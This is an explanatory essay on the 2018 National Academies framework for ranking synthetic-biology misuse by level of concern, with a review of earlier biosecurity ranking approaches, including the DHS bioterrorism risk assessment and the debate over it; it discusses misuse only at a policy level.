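# Ranking synthetic biology threats by capability and feasibility: the 2018 National Academies framework and its parallels in AI

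## What was the 2018 study asked to judge?

The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) is a report on how people might misuse modern biotechnology to cause harm and which misuses deserve the most concern. Biodefense here means protecting people against the deliberate use of disease-causing agents and toxins. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the United States on scientific questions. The Department of Defense sponsored the study, and a committee of 13 experts wrote the report. The committee ranked 12 capabilities, from re-creating known viruses to spreading altered genes through a human population, by their relative level of concern.

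### Synthetic biology and the design-build-test cycle

The committee used "synthetic biology" to mean the concepts, approaches and tools that let people modify or create biological organisms. The members knew this definition was loose. In the study's interim report, the National Academies' *A Proposed Framework for Identifying Potential Biodefense Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2017), they noted that no definition is universally accepted. The simplest one they could offer was that the field "aims to improve the process of genetic engineering".

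Genetic engineering was already decades old around 2000, when, according to the committee, biologists took up practices already common in other branches of engineering. They began to keep registries of standard genetic parts, made heavier use of models to simulate biological systems before building them, and worked in repeated rounds, using the results of each round to improve the next.

Those rounds are the design-build-test cycle, and the committee organised its view of the field around it. Suppose a company wants a yeast that makes a medicine. In the design phase, its researchers work out which genes the yeast will need, often with software that generates many variants and predicts how they will behave. In the build phase, they make the chosen DNA and put it into living cells. Then they test the cells, find that most fall short, and use what they have learned to revise the design. Some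 engineers would add separate steps for specifying the goal, learning from the results and scaling up production, but the committee folded these into the basic three.

The cycle suited people who wanted their work to last, because particular tools in this field go out of date quickly, but their replacements will still help somebody to design, build or test. The cycle also makes it easier to see how one advance depends on another. For example, a laboratory that can build an enormous number of variants gains much less from that ability if it can test only a handful. Because of this dependence, and because some methods are used in all three phases, the committee warned against treating the phases as strictly separate.

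The members did not sharply separate synthetic biology from the rest of biotechnology either, since they expected the tools to spread into all biological research. The name has since shifted, and DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024), in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, call the field "engineering biology". Diane DiEuliis and Michael Imperiale both served on the committee, and the 2024 paper revisits the committee's framework in light of newer research.

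### The request and its three questions

In 2016 the US government had conflicting advice about how much synthetic biology mattered for defence. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, discussed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction in his annual threat assessment to Congress. Two scientific advisory groups, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and JASON, also identified biotechnology as a significant new threat. Several scholars disagreed. According to the National Academies interim report, they argued that a person who wants to cause harm may find a natural pathogen easier to use than an engineered one and just as effective, so synthetic biology adds to the threat of biological weapons without fundamentally changing it, at least for now.

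These positions are less opposed than they look, because "synthetic biology" covers many activities, and some may well make an attack easier while others make no difference for decades. Imperiale, who chaired the committee, said much the same when the final report came out. In the National Academies' news release, *If Misused, Synthetic Biology Could Expand the Possibility of Creating New Weapons* (2018), he said that the field is not harmful in itself and that the level of concern depends on the specific applications or capabilities it may enable. If that is right, an overall verdict on the field is of little use to a defence planner, who needs to know which applications to worry about first.

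According to DiEuliis and colleagues, the Department of Defense, working with other agencies involved in biodefense, requested the study in 2016. The department's Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which exists largely to protect military personnel, sponsored it. But the department asked the committee to consider all US citizens, at home and abroad, in both civilian and military settings. It also wanted the results to be useful to the Department of Homeland Security, the health department's preparedness office and the intelligence community.

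The charge to the committee had two parts. First the members had to develop a framework, meaning an orderly way of judging any given use of the technology. The framework had to address three questions:

- What possible security concerns about synthetic biology are on the horizon?
- What are the time frames in which these concerns might develop?
- What options are there for mitigating them?

Then they had to apply the framework and produce a list and description of potential vulnerabilities. At a public session, the sponsoring department explained that it wanted a tool or process for deciding how much concern any identified use should cause and when that use might become feasible. So it wanted a method it could reuse as well as a set of answers.

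The question about time frames was the hardest of the three to answer. In 2017 the committee planned to consider the present, the next five years and the period beyond that. It expected to be less certain about later periods, and it noted that experts can describe their own confidence with only limited accuracy. By 2018 the members had concluded that nobody could predict precisely when the important developments would arrive, partly because commercial demand and discoveries in other fields would influence the pace. In the summary of the National Academies final report, they listed the bottlenecks and barriers that held each capability back and the developments that might remove them. From this conditional answer, planners can learn what to watch for and roughly why it would matter, but not when to expect it.

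### The committee and how it worked

Imperiale is a virologist at the University of Michigan and a former member of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel. The twelve other members came from universities, industry, government and the nonprofit sector. Several build organisms or the tools for designing them. Kristala Jones Prather of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, engineers microbes to produce small molecules, and Douglas Densmore of Boston University works on design software. Others came from public health, laboratory safety and biodefense policy. Charles Haas of Drexel University and Kara Morgan, whom the interim report's news release lists at the research organisation Battelle, had experience in formal risk assessment. None of the members' biographies in the report describes a career in intelligence, which fits the committee's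 task.

Patrick Boyle, a member of the committee, was head of design at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that makes and sells engineered organisms. The National Academies judged this to be a conflict of interest, which would normally have excluded him. They disclosed the conflict and kept him on the committee because they could not find anyone available who had equivalent experience and no conflict. The people who best know what the newest tools can do often earn a living from them, and a committee without any of them would probably have judged feasibility less well.

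The committee deliberated from about January 2017 to February 2018, meeting seven times in Washington and Irvine, California. Three meetings, in January, May and July 2017, included open sessions, and the other four were closed so that members could argue and write. The committee also held two public webinars in March 2017, where speakers covered earlier attempts at frameworks and the history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The National Academies published a list of about forty invited speakers. Most were academic and industrial researchers, but the list also included officials from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

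The interim report came out in August 2017 and contained the proposed framework but no ranking. The committee then invited comments through an online survey, which it sent to National Academies mailing lists, the members' professional and social networks, and the mailing list of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Most of the replies probably came from people who already work in or near the field. The members reviewed every comment and used the ones they considered relevant to revise the framework. The final report supersedes the interim one, but the committee explained its vocabulary most fully in the interim report.

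The committee used no classified information, partly so that biologists without security clearances could join the discussion and anyone could read the report. The report still went through a security review before release, and the members described possible misuses only in general terms to avoid helping anyone carry them out.

Information the committee had not seen could be brought in later, when its members met military and intelligence personnel on 11 and 12 October 2018 at a workshop that included closed discussions. The National Academies' *Strategies for Identifying and Addressing Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2019) is the published account of that meeting. It reports that D. Christian Hassell, the Defense Department official who had requested the study, said the framework was informing the department's thinking and other agencies were exploring different ways to apply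 it.

### Concern, threat and risk

The committee distinguished between a "threat", a "risk" and a "concern", which mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. Its conclusions are easy to misread without this distinction. The National Academies interim report defines the terms as follows.

A *capability* is an actor's ability to produce and use a harmful biological agent, though in some contexts the committee also used the word for a target's ability to limit the damage. A *vulnerability* is a potentially malicious capability that the country is not currently well protected against. In defence usage, a *threat* is an actor's capability combined with their intent. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

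The committee used its own measure, *concern*, which the interim report describes in two ways. The first is the intensity of the experts' opinion about a potential misuse. The second is the degree to which the committee believes that a hypothetical use could realistically be achieved and could do harm for which the Defense Department may want to prepare. I think both descriptions are needed to understand the ranking, which records the experts' informed judgement about feasibility and harm.

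The committee avoided the word "threat" because intent is half of the definition, and the Defense Department had asked the committee to examine capabilities and leave intent aside. The members also had no access to intelligence about who might be planning an attack or what they might be attempting.

A "risk" estimate, in the technical sense, requires an estimate of the likelihood of harm. That likelihood depends on whether somebody attempts an attack and whether the attempt would succeed. A panel of biologists can usefully assess whether an attempt would succeed, but if it knows nothing about whether anyone will try, it cannot fully estimate the likelihood of harm and therefore cannot estimate the risk.

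This can change the order of a list. For example, two misuses might do equal damage. One is fairly easy, but no group wants to attempt it. The other is very hard, but a well-funded state programme is already working on it. A committee that considers only feasibility and harm will rank the easy one higher. An analyst with good intelligence about these groups may well rank the hard one higher, and neither would be wrong.

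Even so, concern is closely related to risk. It includes a judgement of severity, and its judgement of achievability is one ingredient of likelihood. The four factors that the committee eventually used include the expertise and resources an actor would need, but not the actor's identity or aims. The result could be described as a risk assessment that leaves out intent. The members themselves did not always keep to the distinction between concern and risk. In 2024 DiEuliis and colleagues called the same framework one for assessing risk. That shorthand is convenient, but a reader who takes it literally may think the committee estimated how likely an attack was.

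The word "vulnerability" in the charge raised a smaller difficulty. The committee postponed the subject to the second phase of its work, when it considered how far existing or possible measures might limit the harm from each capability. But a comprehensive assessment of the country's military and civilian defences was outside the study's scope, so the committee could give only a partial account of where protection was weak.

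### What the committee left out

Besides intent, the study excluded attacks on anything other than people. The committee did not consider how someone might modify plants, animals or their diseases to damage agriculture, although it acknowledged that the economic and social effects could be substantial. It also excluded harm to the environment and to materials, except where this would directly affect military personnel, for instance by degrading their protective gear. The members thought that the technologies for such attacks were probably comparable or identical to the ones they examined, and that others might therefore extend the framework. This is plausible for technical feasibility but less obviously true for harm, since a judgement about human casualties does not apply to a ruined harvest. *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy*, a separate National Academies study from 2020, covered a wider set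 of dangers, including threats to economic security.

The committee also did not weigh the benefits of synthetic biology against its dangers. Researchers pursue the field overwhelmingly for good purposes, such as treating disease, raising crop yields and cleaning up pollution, and the same technique can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker. The members stated that neither they nor the sponsor meant to imply that such research should be curtailed. A high place in the ranking is thus a reason to prepare a defence or to watch a line of work closely. Deciding whether to restrict that work would also require knowing what benefits would be lost.

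## How were biological dangers ranked before 2018?

The 2018 committee could draw on many earlier attempts by officials and researchers to list pathogens, kinds of experiment, technologies, ways of obtaining a weapon, and products that companies might one day release. What they chose to list largely determined which dangers they could notice. The National Academies summarised most of these approaches in an appendix to the final report. The main one it left out is a large computer model from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which started a long argument about whether anyone can usefully put a probability on a terrorist's choices.

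### Agents

The simplest method is list-based control, which regulates dangerous things by name. The US select agent list names pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe danger, and a laboratory must register and meet security rules before it may hold any of them. The advantage of a list is clarity, since an inspector can check whether a freezer contains something on it, and a scientist can find out before starting work whether the rules apply.

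Lists of named organisms are a poor guide once people can modify those organisms. A modified strain may be far more dangerous than its listed relatives, and a harmful organism that nobody has made before has no name to list. The 2018 committee therefore warned against relying on lists alone. Lists also don't show how hard each agent would be to obtain or use.

The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, partly addressed the problem of modified strains in its laboratory safety guidelines, which date from the arrival of recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources). The guidelines sort pathogens into risk groups, but they also cover traits such as how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and whether a strain is more hazardous than its parent. A laboratory can therefore tighten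 its precautions for a modified strain before anyone adds it to a list. Because the guidelines deal with accidents, they help a safety officer choose a level of containment but include little about what a hostile person could achieve.

### Experiments

In 2004 a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink looked at what researchers might try to do to an organism. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven experimental aims that should prompt an extra safety and security review, even when the scientific reasons for the work are good:

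- making a vaccine ineffective;
- conferring resistance to antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- making a pathogen more virulent, or making a harmless microbe virulent;
- making a pathogen more transmissible;
- changing the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
- helping an agent to evade diagnosis or detection;
- turning an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The report also prompted the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, where Imperiale later served.

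The US government adopted much of this approach in two policies on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that somebody could readily misuse. The 2012 policy applied to government agencies and the 2014 policy to research institutions. According to the National Academies, the process began with worries that published information might help someone create a dangerous virus, but the policies focused on experiments and did little to control information itself. The policies also had seven categories, most of them close to Fink's. The government added the re-creation of eradicated or extinct agents and work that makes a population more susceptible to an agent.

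The policies also tied the categories to the select agent list. A funder had to consider both the aim of an experiment and the agent involved, which kept the number of reviews manageable but meant that experiments on unlisted agents could again be missed. For example, making a harmless microbe virulent is one of Fink's seven aims, but a proposal to do so could fall outside the policies because the microbe is not a select agent.

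Neither Fink's committee nor the government ranked the seven kinds of experiment. They didn't say, for example, whether defeating a vaccine was more worrying than increasing transmissibility, or which was easier. Reviewers can decide when to look more closely without a ranking, but defence planners need one to divide a limited budget. The rules also work through grant applications and institutional reviews, so they reach only people who are willing to submit to them.

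### Technologies

Another National Academies report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), took a wider view. People often call it the Lemon-Relman report, after its co-chairs, Stanley Lemon and David Relman. Its authors thought that four groups of technologies deserved particular attention:

- those for finding or generating new biological variety;
- those for designing a specific biological entity in advance;
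- those for understanding and manipulating biological systems more fully;
- those for producing, delivering and packaging biologically active materials.

These groups should stay useful for longer than a list of current tools, and they cover methods that work on any organism. However, they are so broad that a large part of modern biology fits into them. The National Academies observed that the scheme is based entirely on the features of the technology. It leaves out who could use a tool and how much harm would follow, so officials can use it to identify what to study further but not to decide which study is most urgent.

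Jonathan Tucker, an arms control scholar, added several of the missing considerations in the "decision framework" he published in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012). He began with how accessible a technology is and how easily someone could misuse it. He then considered its governability, meaning how far rules could realistically control it. This depends on whether the technology has a physical form, how mature it is, how many other technologies came together to create it, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread between countries. Finally, he considered the levels at which controls might work: the state, the institution, the individual, the product or the knowledge itself.

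Governability matters because the most dangerous technology is not always the best target for regulation. Suppose two technologies are equally easy to misuse, but one depends on an expensive machine that three companies make, and the other is software that anyone can copy. A government could license sales of the machine. Licensing would work much less well for the software, so the government might do better to spend its money on vaccines or on detecting outbreaks. A ranking by danger alone would rate the two equally and would not show this difference.

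### Routes to a weapon

All of these approaches can make synthetic biology look alarming without showing that it gives an attacker anything new. The sceptics of 2016 doubted that it did. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that studies biological risks, had a method for testing their argument one agent at a time.

A Gryphon representative presented the method to the committee in January 2017. According to the National Academies, the analysts first considered whether anyone could create a given agent with synthetic biology. If so, they asked what advantages or disadvantages this would have for a malicious actor compared with other ways of getting the agent. They used both answers to decide whether the agent was a near-term threat. In related work, Gryphon had examined whether new biotechnologies might also help with the later steps of making a weapon. The presenter thought they might, but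 would not necessarily be the most effective means, partly because of gaps in knowledge and partly because weapon developers have to test their product throughout development.

This comparison protects well against hype because it measures the difference a technology makes. It works less well for a capability with no traditional equivalent, such as spreading altered genes through a human population, one of the 12 capabilities that the committee ranked. The advantage over older methods is then either total or meaningless, so analysts have to rely on judging how feasible and how harmful the misuse would be.

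The National Defense University, a US military institution, had divided the problem differently. Its 2016 model lays out the development of a biological weapon as a series of steps, and users mark the ones where synthetic biology might help. The university used the model in a tabletop exercise on gene editing. Laying out the steps helps correct the common mistake of assuming that a big improvement in one step is a big improvement overall. If an attacker's main difficulty is in step five, a tool that makes step two ten times faster changes very little. But the model does not define which features of a technology would make it useful, and users still have to judge how much it would help.

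### Applications

Some researchers wanted to rank finished products. Cummings and Kuzma (2017), in *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, argued that synthetic biology is too varied to discuss usefully as a whole and that experts should judge it case by case, before products reach the market. They adapted a scheme other researchers had used to score plant diseases as possible bioterrorism agents, and added benefits and public attitudes.

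They worked with a "policy Delphi", a method in which experts give their views separately over several rounds so that they can speak freely and change their minds. The scores came from an online survey in the second of four rounds, with 34 people in the final sample, about half of them from universities and the rest from government, industry and campaign groups. Each expert scored four applications from 0 to 9 on eight criteria:

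- hazard to human health;
- hazard to the environment;
- how unmanageable the hazards are;
- how irreversible they are;
- how likely the application is to reach commercial use within 15 years;
- lack of benefit to human health;
- lack of benefit to the environment;
- expected public concern.

The experts also rated their confidence in every answer. Cummings and Kuzma then averaged the eight scores, weighting each criterion equally.

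The four applications were reviving the passenger pigeon ("de-extinction"), engineered microbes that supply crops with nitrogen, engineered bacteria that extract metals from the ground ("biomining"), and "cyberplasm", a proposed microscopic robot made partly from living cells. The table gives the published averages. Its last column is a recalculation from the same scores that leaves out the likelihood of commercial use.

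| Application | Average of all eight criteria | Average without commercial likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| De-extinction | 5.44 | 5.82 |
| Plant microbes | 5.03 | 4.84 |
| Biomining | 4.79 | 4.71 |
| Cyberplasm | 4.54 | 4.85 |

The experts saw little benefit in de-extinction and thought its hazards would be hard to manage, so it ranks first whether or not the likelihood of commercialization is counted. That criterion heavily affects the order of the other three. Cyberplasm is last in the published ranking largely because few of the experts expected anyone to sell it, as Cummings and Kuzma suggested. Without the criterion, it moves up to second, almost level with the plant microbes. The plant microbes scored lowest of the four for hazard to human health but came second in the published ranking because they seemed close to the market.

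A single average hides the difference between a serious danger that is far off and a modest one that is close, though giving priority to products that will arrive soon is reasonable. The experts also disagreed a good deal. On most criteria, the standard deviation of their scores was between 1.6 and 2.1 points, while less than one point separates the top and bottom of the overall ranking. Cummings and Kuzma advised caution in using the numbers for current decisions and recommended the scheme mainly for identifying where more information or public discussion is needed.

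The scheme was of limited use to the 2018 committee. None of the scheme's eight criteria is about deliberate misuse, and two are about benefits, which the committee's charge excluded.

### The DHS risk assessment

The most ambitious attempt to rank biological dangers was quantitative. A 2004 presidential directive ordered regular assessments of the biological weapons threat. The Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment on 31 January 2006 and issued the report that October, according to the National Academies. The assessment ranked 28 agents by the number of deaths analysts expected from their use.

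DHS borrowed its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear engineers, who use it to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. The analysts draw an *event tree*. They start with an opening event and draw a branch for each thing that could happen next, then do the same at the end of every branch, until each path reaches an outcome. One complete path is a scenario. Every branch has a probability that may depend on what came before it, and the probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities along its path. The risk of an agent is then:

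risk = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × deaths in that scenario)

For example, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of choosing a certain agent, a 20% chance of then producing it, and a 50% chance of then carrying out the attack. The scenario has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. If it would kill 1,000 people, it adds 10 expected deaths to the agent's total.

The real tree had 17 stages, from the start of an attack to the response, and in theory as many as 350 million paths for each agent, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. Many paths ended early because the attack failed or the authorities stopped it, so DHS reported far fewer scenarios, from 1,184 for one agent to 192,928 for another. Experts supplied the probabilities. Because they were unsure of them, DHS asked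 for a range for each one, and its software drew from those ranges 500 times to show how much the results varied.

At DHS's request, the National Research Council, which then carried out such studies for the National Academies, appointed a panel to review the method. In its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, the panel advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

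The panel objected mainly to how DHS modelled terrorists. DHS had treated an attacker's decisions like equipment failures, as random events whose probabilities experts had estimated beforehand. But a terrorist can study the country's defences and change plans, while the chance that a reactor valve will fail does not depend on what engineers have written about it. The panel held that for decisions this complex, the analysis should produce the probabilities rather than take them as inputs.

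A model with fixed attack probabilities can overstate the benefit of a defense because it ignores how attackers respond. Suppose experts give a 10% probability to an attack with agent X, and the government then buys a large stock of medicine against X. The model shows fewer deaths from X and no other change. A real attacker who hears about the medicine may switch to agent Y, and the model leaves out the resulting deaths. The panel therefore wanted DHS to calculate attackers' likely choices from their goals and capabilities. It offered three examples: a decision model that runs on ordinary commercial software; a model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds and the defender reacts; and a model from game theory.

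The panel also criticised the way DHS presented its results. DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so that the figures added up to 1, and it did not publish the total. The results therefore showed the order of the agents but not the size of the danger. Two agents with expected deaths of 9 and 1 would get shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and so would two agents with expected deaths of 90,000 and 10,000, though a government would want to spend very different sums in the two cases. The panel also considered much of the model's complexity unnecessary. Using the average of each probability would have given the same answer as using a range, and the model of how disease spreads required data that did not exist for these agents. Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the panel, summarised the case for a wider audience with Borio and other colleagues in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism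 Risk Assessment* (2008).

### Can anyone put a probability on a terrorist's choice?

In a technical review of the panel's draft, DHS (2008) disputed the panel's verdict. It said that the probabilities already reflected terrorists' aims and decisions, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had considered both. Stephen Pollock, a member of the panel, had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. DHS also said that almost all the mathematical errors the panel believed it had found were misunderstandings. A simpler analysis that DHS had run alongside the event tree had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities.

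DHS objected to two of the panel's alternatives because they assumed that terrorists would choose whatever caused the most harm, which implies that terrorists know what that is. After a decade of sophisticated modelling, the US government could not always predict the consequences of an attack, and DHS thought it unrealistic to expect terrorists to do better. A sound model would have to use the consequences that terrorists believe would follow, and nobody had data on those beliefs. DHS also attached a letter that two risk analysts had written to the president of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2008, disputing the panel's central recommendation after polling other experts in the field.

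The argument then moved to the journals, where Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They accepted that terrorists adapt and that game theory could help, but saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of a natural disaster or an equipment failure. In both cases, they said, experts state what they believe given what they know.

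Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the difference is fundamental, because an attacker can react to the assessment itself. Suppose the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood and the attacker reads the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, publishing the ranking has made it wrong. If the attacker is unsure what would work and picks whatever the defender ranks first, the top prediction comes true whichever attack it names, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

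Brown and Cox used an invented example to show that keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. An attacker can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would save 900,000 lives if the attacker chose it, or lightly for both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker chose.

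Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice. If the attacker is certain to choose it, the defender should concentrate on B, because heavy preparation for B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while light preparation for both plans saves an average of 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. The attacker uses B if it will, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy preparation for B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but light preparation for both now saves 480,000 + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000, making it the better policy. The better policy changed because the attacker could learn something, even though the defender's knowledge of the two plans stayed the same. A defender who relies on a single best estimate has no protection against that.

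Gerald Brown had served on the review panel and Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, so both were defending their own work. DHS had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether terrorists can calculate the most harmful attack. Its defence of the probabilities is weaker. Even if an analyst thinks hard about how terrorists adapt before writing down "10%", nobody else can check that number, and it stays the same when the defences change. The agreement between DHS's two analyses adds little support, because both could share the same mistaken view of the adversary. However, the example from Brown and Cox shows only that fixed probabilities can lead to bad decisions, not how often the DHS ranking did.

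DHS kept the assessment and said publicly that it would adopt all of the panel's "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

*Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004 and needed more specific guidance on how to use them. DHS officials told GAO about a project to estimate how much each of 102 programmes could reduce the risk, which is closer to what the panel had wanted. GAO later reported that DHS also used the model to find data that were very uncertain and had a large effect on the results, and directed its laboratory research towards them. That is probably a safer use of the model than ranking agents, because it depends less on guessing what terrorists will choose.

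### What the 2018 committee took from this work

The National Academies explained in the interim report that the committee meant to build on the earlier frameworks, not replace them. The committee's 2017 proposal covered the technology, the people who might use it, the making of a weapon and the country's ability to limit the harm. Tucker's influence is clear in the attention to access, maturity and mitigation, and the steps towards a weapon resemble the National Defense University's model. The experiments in the Fink report and the later policies gave the committee examples of harmful results that a technology might make possible.

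The committee decided against open-ended "red-teaming", a common method in security work in which experts play an adversary and invent attacks. It thought the method unsuitable for synthetic biology because there were too few real cases to serve as evidence, people can imagine an almost unlimited number of misuses, and it is hard to draw general conclusions from individual stories.

The committee's 2017 list of earlier works includes neither the DHS assessment nor the 2008 review. By leaving intent aside, the members avoided the dispute over terrorists' choices. A judgement that something is technically difficult does not become false when an attacker reads it, as a forecast of the attacker's next move might. But leaving out intent also meant that the committee could say little about who might attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, had warned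 of this problem in its comments on earlier assessments. It cited a senior intelligence official who told Congress in 2006 that the key questions were mostly not highly technical and concerned the intentions and capabilities of real adversaries.

The panel's complaint about relative figures also applies to the committee's work, because a ranking by relative concern does not show how dangerous the top-ranked threats are.

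The committee took longer to settle on what to rank. In 2017 it proposed assessing technologies and applications, such as genome editing and automated biological design, but in its final report it assessed capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus. An attacker might need several technologies to do that, and one technology might serve several attacks, so a planner can connect a capability to a possible harm more directly than they can a technology.

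## How does the framework reach a level of concern?

The committee assessed each capability, such as re-creating a known virus, on four factors: usability of the technology, usability as a weapon, requirements of actors, and potential for mitigation. Each factor is divided into narrower elements. The committee then compared the 12 capabilities and gave each a level of concern relative to the others. It explained the factors in detail but did not use a formula to combine them into a level of concern.

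### The four factors and their elements

Appendix C of the final report lists about 80 example questions, grouped under 13 elements, and analysts can add others. The appendix mostly does not specify which answers are worrying. The interim report does so for many of the questions, and it is usually clear for the rest.

| Factor | Element | What analysts consider | Concern is higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
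| Usability of the technology | Ease of use | How much skill, equipment and prior knowledge the work takes | Tested methods and ready-made supplies exist |
| | Rate of development | How fast the technology is improving, and why | It improves every year and has several markets |
| | Barriers to use | What still holds users back | Few gaps remain |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery | Whether synthetic biology helps an attacker to produce an agent and expose people to it | Steps that used to be difficult become easier or unnecessary |
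| | Scope of casualty | How many people an attack could harm, how badly and for how long | The harm is severe, widespread or lasting |
| | Predictability of results | How confident an attacker could be of the outcome | The agent would need little testing |
| Requirements of actors | Access to expertise | Which skills the work needs and how common they are | Many people have the skills and can work alone |
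| | Access to resources | What the equipment, materials, labour and secrecy would cost | Costs are low or falling |
| | Organizational footprint requirements | How many people and what premises the work needs | A small group with ordinary facilities could do it |
| Potential for mitigation | Deterrence and prevention capabilities | Whether regulation or other measures could stop the capability from developing | The technology is widespread and hard to control |
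| | Capability to recognize an attack | Whether anyone would notice the preparations or the outbreak | Preparations look like ordinary research, or the illness looks natural |
| | Attribution capabilities | Whether investigators could trace the attack to its source | The agent carries little evidence of who made it |
| | Consequence management capabilities | Whether public health measures and medicines would limit the harm | Existing responses would not work |

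To judge ease of use, analysts consider how difficult the laboratory procedure is, how reliable the published data are, whether a company would supply what is needed, and how much tacit knowledge the work takes. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and that written instructions do not fully convey. A technology can be easy to use for one purpose and difficult for another, so analysts can only judge its ease of use with a particular purpose in mind.

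A technology's rate of development affects the level of concern, but not always in the same direction. According to the National Academies interim report, a new technology usually improves rapidly while its developers compete for customers. If it succeeds, they space out the improvements to recover the cost of each version. A technology that is advancing fast generally deserves more concern than one that experts think is far off. But a mature technology may be easier to misuse because it is common, and an outdated one may still be good enough to do harm.

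A barrier lowers concern for as long as it lasts. It also shows where concern could rise suddenly, especially if researchers have strong commercial or medical reasons to remove it. If an analyst records the gap in knowledge behind a "low concern" rating, others can watch for progress in closing it.

The questions about production and delivery cover whether synthetic biology might make a traditional step in weapon development easier or unnecessary. The committee noted that these steps had in effect limited biological weapons to a few well-resourced states during the Cold War, so removing one could change who is able to attempt an attack.

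In the interim report, scope of casualty covers three kinds of harm. Medical harm depends on how many people are affected and how severe and lasting their illness is. Psychological harm can also affect people who were never exposed. The third kind is disruption to how a group or country functions, for example when staff have to abandon their normal duties to respond. An attack that made few people ill could therefore still cause considerable concern.

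Predictability matters because an attacker who cannot be sure of the result may need a long programme of testing. However, the committee acknowledged that some well-resourced attackers might risk using an unreliable technology. Unpredictability probably hinders a military programme that needs dependable weapons more than it hinders a group that would be satisfied with any success.

Higher requirements and greater potential for mitigation, the last two factors, both mean *less* concern. If an attack needs only a few people, more groups can attempt it, and the authorities are less likely to notice them. Resources are harder to assess from the type of actor alone. The interim report points out that a wealthy individual could have more money for an attack than a group backed by a poor state.

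Mitigation includes measures taken before an attack as well as the response to it. One measure can serve several purposes. A vaccine stockpile, for example, limits the harm if an attack occurs and may also deter attackers. Preparations for an attack are hard to recognise because legitimate and hostile work may use the same equipment, and because synthetic biology often offers several routes to the same result. Attribution comes too late to help the first victims, but it lets the authorities prosecute those responsible and stop them from attacking again.

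The factors also make it easier to divide the work among specialists. The National Academies summary recommends a framework partly because it lets biotechnology experts work with experts in intelligence and public health. A molecular biologist, for example, may know why a technique fails but have little idea how soon a hospital would recognise an unusual outbreak.

### From a grid of technologies to a ranking of capabilities

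In 2017 the committee proposed a grid with seven factors as the columns and technologies and applications as the rows, grouped by their place in the design-build-test cycle. The members had considered ranking pathogens, the main method in earlier biosecurity assessments, but decided against it because synthetic biology has many possible uses, some of which involve no pathogen. They also thought it too limiting to start from a list of worrying traits, as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had done for one class of experiments.

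The National Academies committee expected to begin by rating each technology on each factor, for example as high, medium or low, and then to compare the ratings across the whole grid. It warned users not to treat the grid as a checklist or an algorithm. Some boxes would not apply to a given technology, and the committee thought it wrong to consider any box in isolation or to give them all equal weight.

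One reason was that the factors can depend on each other. The committee called these "if-then" relationships, in which a technology or factor may not deserve much concern unless another is also present. For example, a fall in a machine's price may matter little if the people who can now afford it don't know how to use it, but it matters much more if that skill also becomes common.

The final framework has four factors, down from seven in 2017, because the committee combined the four that dealt with mitigation into one. With equal weights, this would have cut mitigation's share of the total from four-sevenths to one quarter, although the questions about it had barely changed. The committee had rejected equal weights, so it did not face this problem directly, but anyone who converts the framework into a spreadsheet will have to deal with it.

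In 2017 the committee treated cost as an element of the technology, but Appendix C lists it under the resources an actor needs. That is a better place for it, because some actors can afford a price that others can't. The committee also renamed "attributes of actors" to "requirements of actors", which suits a study that had no information about particular attackers.

Switching from assessing technologies to assessing capabilities made many of the questions easier to answer. A capability such as making existing bacteria more dangerous is still broad, but its purpose is clear enough for experts to discuss the likely harm, the skills involved and the possible defences.

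The committee first analyzed each capability individually and qualitatively. It considered the current state of the technology, whether it could produce an effective weapon, what an attacker would need, and which measures might prevent an attack or reduce its effects. The committee then gave each capability an overall level of concern relative to the others. The levels in the summary are highest, moderate-to-high, moderate, lower and minimal.

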